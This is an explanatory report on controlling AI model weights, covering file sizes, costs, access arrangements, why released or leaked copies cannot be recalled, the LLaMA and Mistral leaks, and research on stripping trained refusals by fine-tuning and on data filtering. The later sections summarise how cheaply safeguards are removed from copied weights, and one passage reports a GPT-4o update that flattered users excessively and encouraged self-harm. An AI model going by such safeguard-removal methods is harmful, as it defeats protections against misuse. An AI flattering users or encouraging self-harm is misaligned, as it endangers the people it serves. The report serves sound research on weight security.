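# Keeping AI model weights under the developer's control, and the risk of irreversible proliferation

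## What model weights are and what controlling them means

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Developers store them in a file, and anyone who has the file, suitable hardware and a description of the model's structure can run the model with its full capabilities. Control over the weights is the power to decide who runs the model and on what terms, to monitor its use, to change it and to withdraw it. A developer has that power as long as every copy is on machines it controls. Irreversible proliferation is the spread of copies beyond the point where anyone can find, limit or delete them all.

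Developers differ over how much control to keep. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download. Anthropic, an American company, sells access to its Claude models but keeps the weights to itself. Publishing weights lets researchers and small firms build on systems they could not afford to train, but it also gives those systems to people no developer would accept as customers.

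### From training to a file

Today's leading models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections running from each layer to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode what the model can do, though no programmer chose any of them. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights from theft uses the word for all the learned numbers, including the "biases" that adjust each unit's output.

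The size of a weight file is the number of weights times the space each one takes. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes according to Our World in Data, or four bytes each. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 in little more than twice the space because it uses a four-bit format, or half a byte per weight, according to Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*. The sizes of the strongest closed models have not been made public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI on the two models Anthropic launched in June 2026, lists the parameter count among the facts the company did not disclose.

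Most of the work of building a model happens in pre-training, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the same weights at a fraction of the expense. Bengio and colleagues cite a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000. Running the model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. The model takes in the user's text as tokens (pieces of words, about four for every three words), processes them through its layers, and produces an answer.

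Commercial products wrap more software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. This software is not in the weights file, so a copy of the weights doesn't include it. A copy does include the safeguards that developers build in by training the model to refuse certain requests.

### Why a copy is worth so much

RAND compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use.

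Both figures are out of date. *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts estimates from the research institute Epoch AI up to July 2026, which show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Using a frontier model also costs more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, or about five cents for a thousand words of output. These prices include the company's margin, whereas RAND estimated a cost, so the two are not exactly comparable. But the costs of training and use have risen by roughly the same factor, and the gap between them looks about as wide as it was.

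Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights also benefits from spending beyond the final training run, including failed experiments and staff salaries. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the largest expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini were chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each.

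Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Someone with a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to serve those customers and needs only enough hardware for their own use. For Kimi K3, a home computer or office workstation is not enough, according to the rental firm Thunder Compute. A competitor, Vast.ai, says in its guide *Kimi K3* that a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips is enough, and it rents out such servers on demand. Both firms make money by renting out hardware, but the requirement they describe is plausible for a file of that size, and it is far smaller than the tens of thousands of chips needed for pre-training.

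### The powers that make up control

A developer that runs its model on its own machines can refuse customers and close accounts. It can also set conditions of use and enforce them, because it sees the requests and can look for patterns of abuse. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the model or its filters once for every user. It can also switch the model off. Open-weight developers have less control in nearly all these respects. Bengio and colleagues note that these developers can issue a corrected version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, which is a reason for caution about its policy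 views, but Bengio and colleagues, who do not sell models, agree with Amodei on these points.

A developer can keep a model inside the company, post its weights file on a public website, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Bengio and colleagues describe seven grades of openness, the highest of which includes releasing training data and code, but control over the weights depends on who has the file.

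| Arrangement | Who has the file | What the developer keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | Every power | Nothing; its own staff are the only users |
| Hosted access | The developer | Every power | Outsiders can question the model and collect its answers |
| Copies on a partner's machines | The developer and the partner | Terms, by contract; repair and withdrawal, if the partner cooperates | Sole custody, and some of the admission and monitoring if the partner serves its own customers |
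| Licensed copies for named recipients | Each recipient | The choice of recipients; terms, by contract | Monitoring and repair; withdrawal depends on each recipient deleting its copy |
| Open weights | Anyone | Licence terms, against users it can identify and sue | Admission, monitoring, repair and withdrawal |

Hosted access can mean a chat application, an interface through which other software sends requests, or a service that fine-tunes the model to order without releasing the weights. A developer can also give more capable access to users it has vetted. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its models to find security flaws, without handing over the weights.

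Hosted access and copies on a partner's machines are less distinct than they appear in the table. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers. The first three also compete with it. Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centres, but Forlini reports that outside partners will manage those too. So a developer may choose every user and read every log while another company's employees maintain the machines that store the weights. Confidential computing, meaning hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory even while in use, could stop those employees from reading the weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026)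 asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, which suggests that these leaders don't consider the problem solved.

Giving licensed copies to named recipients is a large step beyond that. An auditor who receives full access before a release, an option Bengio and colleagues mention, may end up with the weights file. The developer still knows who has the file and can sue over a breach. But it no longer sees what the recipient does with the model, and its control is only as good as the recipient's security.

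Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, the licence is its only remaining means of control. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to any person who obtains a copy, with some conditions. According to Thunder Compute's summary, firms with annual revenue above $20 million that sell access to the model need a separate agreement, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must credit Kimi K3. Such terms work on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do little to restrain an anonymous user with a rented server.

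### Which models are sensitive

Most models do not need this kind of protection. RAND's study excludes models whose weights are not "critical to secure", and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. A sensitive model has abilities that could cause serious public harm if anyone could use them without limits, most often cited as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

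A company may guard a harmless model because it would be valuable to rivals. If the weights leak, the company bears most of the loss, but a leak of a sensitive model harms people who had no say in how well the company protected it. RAND gives this as the reason the security of sensitive models concerns the public as well as shareholders.

Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of the category. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported in April that Claude Mythos was the first model the company had publicly judged too risky for general release. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, only to selected partners, and described its cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model in the world. On the same day it launched Fable 5 for everyone. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a public version with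 safeguards, including classifiers that screen for unsafe use. Such classifiers run alongside the model, so a thief who stole the weights would get the model without the screening. The weights can therefore remain sensitive even when the product is fit for the general public.

Deciding which models belong in the category is harder than defining it. In 2024, RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk a nascent field and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. One reason to do this is that publishing a dangerous model can't be undone, whereas a developer that guards a harmless model can still publish it later. But guarding a model forgoes whatever good it would have done in the meantime. RAND also notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so the default is only useful before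 then.

### Why guard the weights and not something else

A developer's other secrets are the architecture (the plan of layers and connections, set before training starts), the training data, and its staff's know-how. RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on the weights.

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief more than stealing its architecture. The weights combine everything that went into training, so a thief who has them needs only the hardware to run them and the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. A thief with only the architecture would still need the data, chips and skill to train the model. For example, Kimi K3's description page lists the number of layers (93), the number of specialised sub-networks (896), how many of them handle each token (16) and a dozen similar figures, but anyone using that list to reproduce the model would still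 have to pay to train it.

RAND's other reason for focusing on weights is practical, because they are easier to secure than the architecture or the training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights have neither problem. Plenty of software uses them, but hardly any of it needs unrestricted access to the whole file, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that answer requests and resist copying. RAND also assumed that frontier models take up terabytes and would grow substantially, which makes theft easier to notice or block. That assumption has held up less well than the others, judging by Kimi K3, whose four-bit format offset most of the increase in file size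 from its additional parameters.

RAND's case is most open to challenge on know-how. If only a tenth of a developer's research computing goes into final training runs, most of the money buys knowledge of what works, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns this from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. Researchers' knowledge may therefore be worth nearly as much as the weights to a well-funded rival company or a state. RAND does not deny that such secrets need protection, but it treats them as outside its scope. The rival would still have to buy or rent the chips, assemble the data and carry out the final run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. A criminal group or a lone extremist can do none of that, however good their information, so they would need a copy of the weights to get such a model.

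## Why a released or stolen model cannot be recalled

An ordinary weights file has no expiry date, and running it does not require contact with the developer. Someone with a copy can store it on an unplugged disk and run the model years later. A developer that discovers in the meantime that the model is dangerous can ask people to delete their copies but cannot disable those copies.

Irreversible proliferation means that copies of a model persist after the developer stops distributing it, revoking someone's permission doesn't stop their copy from working, and anyone with a copy can alter it and pass on the altered version. This is true whether the developer published the weights, a customer leaked them or a thief took them. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, counts all of these as proliferation. A thief who keeps the file private has not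 yet spread it, but the developer can't stop the thief from publishing it later.

A licence can let a developer revoke permission to use a released model, but a user who ignores the revocation still has a working copy. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, for example, lets the company end a user's permission after a breach and requires the user to delete the weights and anything derived from them, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*.

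A model is even harder to recall once someone has altered it, because the developer may not recognise it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists changes a recipient can make without the developer's knowledge, including retraining the model for another purpose, combining it with other models, compressing it to run more cheaply and building it into an autonomous agent. Most users don't need the skill to make such changes themselves because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

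A developer might in principle build in a means of recall before the weights get out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) described two lines of research in a submission to the US government. Hardware-specific models would run only on certain chips, so a leaked file would be useless elsewhere. Developers train "self-destructing" models to be hard to fine-tune for particular tasks, though the models don't delete themselves, despite the name. MIRI concluded that without such methods there is likely no way to regain control of widely available weights. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about schemes that encrypt the weights and require an authorised key to run them, but they say nobody has demonstrated these on a frontier model.

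### Hosted models and rival models

A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone and later restore it. Anthropic withdrew two of its hosted models in June 2026 under a US government order and brought them back in July. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025, one hosted and one open-weight. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

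Rivals who train an equally capable model themselves pose a different problem. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) borrows the word "diffusion" for the growing number of developers who can build models somewhat behind the frontier. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold each year. On this trend, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million next year and $100,000 in five years.

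Capabilities spread to other developers however well the original developer guards its weights. But each new developer still has to pay to train its own model, and can then keep it hosted and switch it off if necessary. A leak gives others the model without the expense or delay of training, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. Even deleting every copy of a model would change little if people could download an equally capable one elsewhere, which is why disputes about publication so often focus on marginal risk.

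### Why asking people to delete their copies fails

Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model and the developer asks all of them to delete it. Each complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that every copy disappears is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about one chance in 23,000. On average ten copies would survive, and a single survivor is enough to make more.

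If each holder independently has a 99% chance of deleting its copies, the chance that all of them do so falls below one half with only 69 holders. For an even chance with 1,000 holders, each would need about a 99.93% chance of doing so.

The obvious assumption to question is that holders decide independently. Many holders might respond to the same court order or alarming news, and if their decisions moved together, the chance of complete deletion would be higher, though never above 0.99, the chance that any one of them complies. The other assumptions favor the developer. They are that the developer knows who all the holders are, that nobody makes new copies while the requests go out, and that every holder has the same high chance of complying. Someone who wanted the model for a crime would presumably refuse, and one holder who is certain to refuse brings the probability of complete deletion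 to zero.

A partial recall can still be useful. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. This probably matters most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which a home computer cannot run. Removing such a model from the main download sites and rental services would deter casual users. It would do much less to stop a well-funded group that already has the file and its own servers, and Tse and colleagues think such groups pose most of the misuse risk from the largest models.

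### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. About a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the full set of models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

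Other users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host code and AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository named llama-dl. Users had already copied the repository hundreds of times. Because Meta alleged that most of the copies also infringed its rights, GitHub acted against the entire network of 403 repositories.

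That one letter led to many removals, but GitHub had no control over BitTorrent. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that the model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who signed the letter, asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model since. They also questioned the word "leak", arguing that Meta should have known a model distributed this way would spread.

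Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA for under $600. CFG reports that they took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub, where anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could follow them.

The other leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it performed unusually well and began guessing where it came from. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama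 2. A watermark can help show where a copy came from, but it doesn't stop the copy from running.

Mistral did not try to get the model back. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. About a year later, the original poster, miqudev, still had them on the *miqu-1-70b* page, in three versions of 25 to 49 gigabytes, each small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

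By then other people had altered the model. One user produced an uncompressed version. Another, wolfram, interleaved that version's layers with copies of themselves to make a model one and a half times the size (*miqu-1-103b-GGUF*). Others compressed wolfram's model into further formats. Even if Mistral had persuaded the original poster to delete everything, these later versions would have remained. wolfram also argues on the model's page that nobody owns the copyright in weights because a machine produced them, which is the opposite of what Meta told GitHub.

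Neither company attempted an all-out recall, so the leaks do not show how much a determined developer with government backing could achieve. They are better evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. LLaMA leaked in about a week through a group of users Meta had chosen, and Mistral's model leaked through an employee of one of its customers.

### How the danger of a copy changes over time

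A weights file stays the same after release, but people get better at using it. MIRI's submission gives this as a reason why a developer can't permanently certify a model as harmless. New prompting methods, new software around the model and further fine-tuning have all brought out abilities that the developer's own tests missed, and MIRI considers these gains hard to predict. Many more people look for such gains when the weights are public.

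Casper and colleagues call such hidden abilities "capability overhangs". They cite work from 2025 in which fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples and having it reason in repeated steps significantly improved on its advertised abilities. Anyone who had kept an older open-weight model could try the same methods on it, and the developer's safety tests at release would not cover the resulting model.

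Connecting a released model to a search engine might also supply some of the dangerous knowledge that its developer kept out. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that was ignorant of biological threats because of this filtering. It could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. It is uncertain how much capability a model can gain this way, because nobody had directly compared such a model with a knowledgeable one on complex, real tasks.

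Developers can look for some of these abilities by attacking their own model before release, for example by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. Even a thorough test covers only the methods that exist at the time. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a model gains new tools or training methods. After a bad result, a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but they write that the response to a published one has to come from the rest of the ecosystem, which in practice means download sites, hosting companies and whoever defends the likely targets.

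A copy does lose value as better models appear, and a thief gets none of the developer's later improvements. In 2024 MIRI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than one year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* at several months. The leaked Mistral model briefly rivalled the best open models, but in August 2026 wolfram's version of it had 28 downloads in the preceding month, and the Hugging Face page for another derivative, *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, showed five.

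This decline matters more to a competitor than to someone planning an attack. A company loses interest in a model once a better one is available, but a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after a stronger one comes out. The rest of the world's ability to cope may change, however. Software companies can use newer models to find and repair the flaws an old model can exploit, so an old copy probably becomes less useful for hacking. Defences against a pathogen take longer to build. Tse and colleagues allow for this by weighing a model's abilities against the resilience of the society that receives it, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year may be acceptable later.

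### The argument for keeping options open

No developer can undo a release, so waiting has value whenever there is something to learn in the meantime. Economists call this option value.

Suppose that releasing a model now would bring a benefit of 10, and that waiting first would reduce the benefit by 1. There is a 5% chance that the model is seriously dangerous, in which case releasing it does harm of 100. If it is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that waiting reveals this and the developer never releases it.

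| Situation | Probability | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not dangerous | 95% | 10 | 9 |
| It is dangerous and waiting reveals it | 4% | 10 − 100 = −90 | 0 |
| It is dangerous and waiting does not reveal it | 1% | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9 − 100 = −91 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 5 | 7.64 |

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it now brings a benefit of 10 but causes harm of 100 if it is dangerous. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. Suppose also that waiting reduces the benefit to 9 but gives the developer an 80% chance of discovering any danger and withholding the model. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (9 − 100) = 7.64, so the developer should wait, even though the model is very probably harmless.

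If the chance of danger is only 0.5%, releasing now becomes the better choice, worth 9.5 compared with about 8.86 for waiting. With the other numbers unchanged, the two choices are equal when the chance of danger is about 1.4%. At a 5% chance of danger, waiting is better only if the tests run in that time have more than about a 22% chance of revealing the problem.

By this argument, if the developer waits once and finds no sign of danger, it should release the model. The chance that the model is dangerous has then fallen from 5% to about 1%, so a second wait on the same terms would do more harm than good.

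The result depends on release being irreversible. If the developer could recall every copy once a danger appeared and before anyone did harm, it would lose nothing by releasing at once. The example also assumes that the developer counts harm to strangers as fully as its own gains, can roughly estimate the risks, and acts on those estimates. It ignores the possibility that someone steals the weights during the wait, and it assumes that no rival publishes an equal model in the meantime. If a rival does, much of the harm may happen anyway, and the developer may have given up part of the benefit with little reduction in harm. Because the gap between open and closed models has shrunk to months, this last assumption is probably the weakest for any developer that is not well ahead.

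Companies sometimes consider this irreversibility before releasing a model. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model a week before its planned launch to allow more safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his post: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after Altman's announcement, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

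A developer can also reduce the drawbacks of delaying a weight release by offering hosted access first. Customers then get much of the benefit, while the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages for this reason. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

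## What someone who holds the weights can do

Someone who copies a model's weights gets only its inner safeguards, which are in the weights. Developers create these by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. The copy does not include the outer safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and other controls around a hosted model.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What it does to someone with a copy |
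|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Works until someone trains it away |
| Knowledge left out of training | In the weights, as a gap | Works until someone fills the gap |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software | Nothing |
| Monitoring | The developer's logs and staff | Nothing |
| Rate limits (caps on the number of requests) | The developer's servers | Nothing |
| Account bans | The developer's customer records | Nothing |

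Someone who runs the model on their own server isn't subject to a hosted service's rate limits. If an attack takes hundreds of attempts to work, they can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the server, whereas the same attempts on a hosted service might attract notice.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers "the same underlying model" under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on the pair, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

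When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026, it explained some of the safeguards around Fable. If a user asked Fable about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set this switch cautiously, accepting that it would catch some harmless requests, and reported that it was triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Neither the switch nor the weaker model is in Fable's weights, so someone who stole the weights would have roughly what Anthropic's vetted customers get from Mythos, but without Anthropic monitoring the use.

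The thief would still face whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. Mythos presumably has some, since Anthropic runs its standard tests of harmful requests on it. But those refusals would be the only safeguard left against misuse of some serious abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

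The same document reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but someone with the weights doesn't need one. As filters improve, they reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from theft, so theft probably makes up a growing share of the remaining risk.

### How well trained refusals survive

Early research, reviewed in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that refusals are easy to remove. In 2023, Jain and colleagues reported that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing abilities, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. Refusals have the same weakness because developers mostly teach them by fine-tuning. Other work from 2023 found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could undo safeguards, so a company that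 adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally weaken the model's safeguards.

By 2024 several groups were working on tamper-resistant training, which aims to produce weights that keep their safeguards when someone retrains them. One approach simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them. Two later evaluations of a prominent method, TAR, found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

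OpenAI got a similar result with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The researchers note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many other open models.

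The situation had improved little by the end of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still warns that users can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are published (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The computing needed to attack a small model costs little. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $136. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, and attacking a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more.

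### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that never learned the knowledge would be harder to corrupt. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

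The researchers began with a keyword search that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list, such as "pathogen". For the main phase of training, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they did the same for one model. For another, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training.

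To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning did not decline.

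The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text did not restore their missing knowledge.

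O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 steps as a large number, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would more likely run short of good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But nobody has worked out how much of it an attacker would need, so the strength of this barrier is uncertain.

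Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, did the same to o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts, and compared the two. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Still, a model trained on half of the available material on a subject can presumably learn most of it, since the same facts appear in many documents.

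Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model can only get from a small set of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data. This often raised the model's score on the weapons-related questions, possibly because it made the model attend more to biology in general.

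### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model trained without dangerous information can still use that information when someone supplies it in the prompt. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment mentioned earlier, a filtered model answered questions about biological threats once it had the right paper. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the summary, so filtering and circuit breaking covered different weaknesses. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the summaries.

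O'Brien and colleagues offer the reasonable reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, so can the person using the model, who may gain little from having the model read it. But they designed their questions to be trivial for a layperson who had the summary. A more capable model would probably be better at harder tasks, such as combining fifty papers into a workable plan, and filtering would then offer less protection.

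A developer that hosts its model can use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing sensitive knowledge in a database separate from the weights, which the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. A thief who took only the weights would not get that knowledge. Access to Fable and Mythos similarly depends on whether the user is trusted, but their full abilities are in the weights.

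### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skill

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, according to the company's announcement on the Kimi website. According to the summary of Moonshot's findings in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training text and security exercises in the model's practice tasks. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

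The company then compared versions with and without the removal on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on everything succeeded in 90.5% of tasks and the released version in 81%. The original Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

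The released version therefore failed 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. But the additional training had raised the score by about 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. As Maier points out, 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. It is also lower than what people could already get from DeepSeek, so by Moonshot's figures the release added less risk than the score alone suggests.

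Hacking may be hard to remove by filtering. Someone who understands how programs work and can test ideas patiently already has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. Moonshot was also at a disadvantage because it began with a finished model that already solved a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start.

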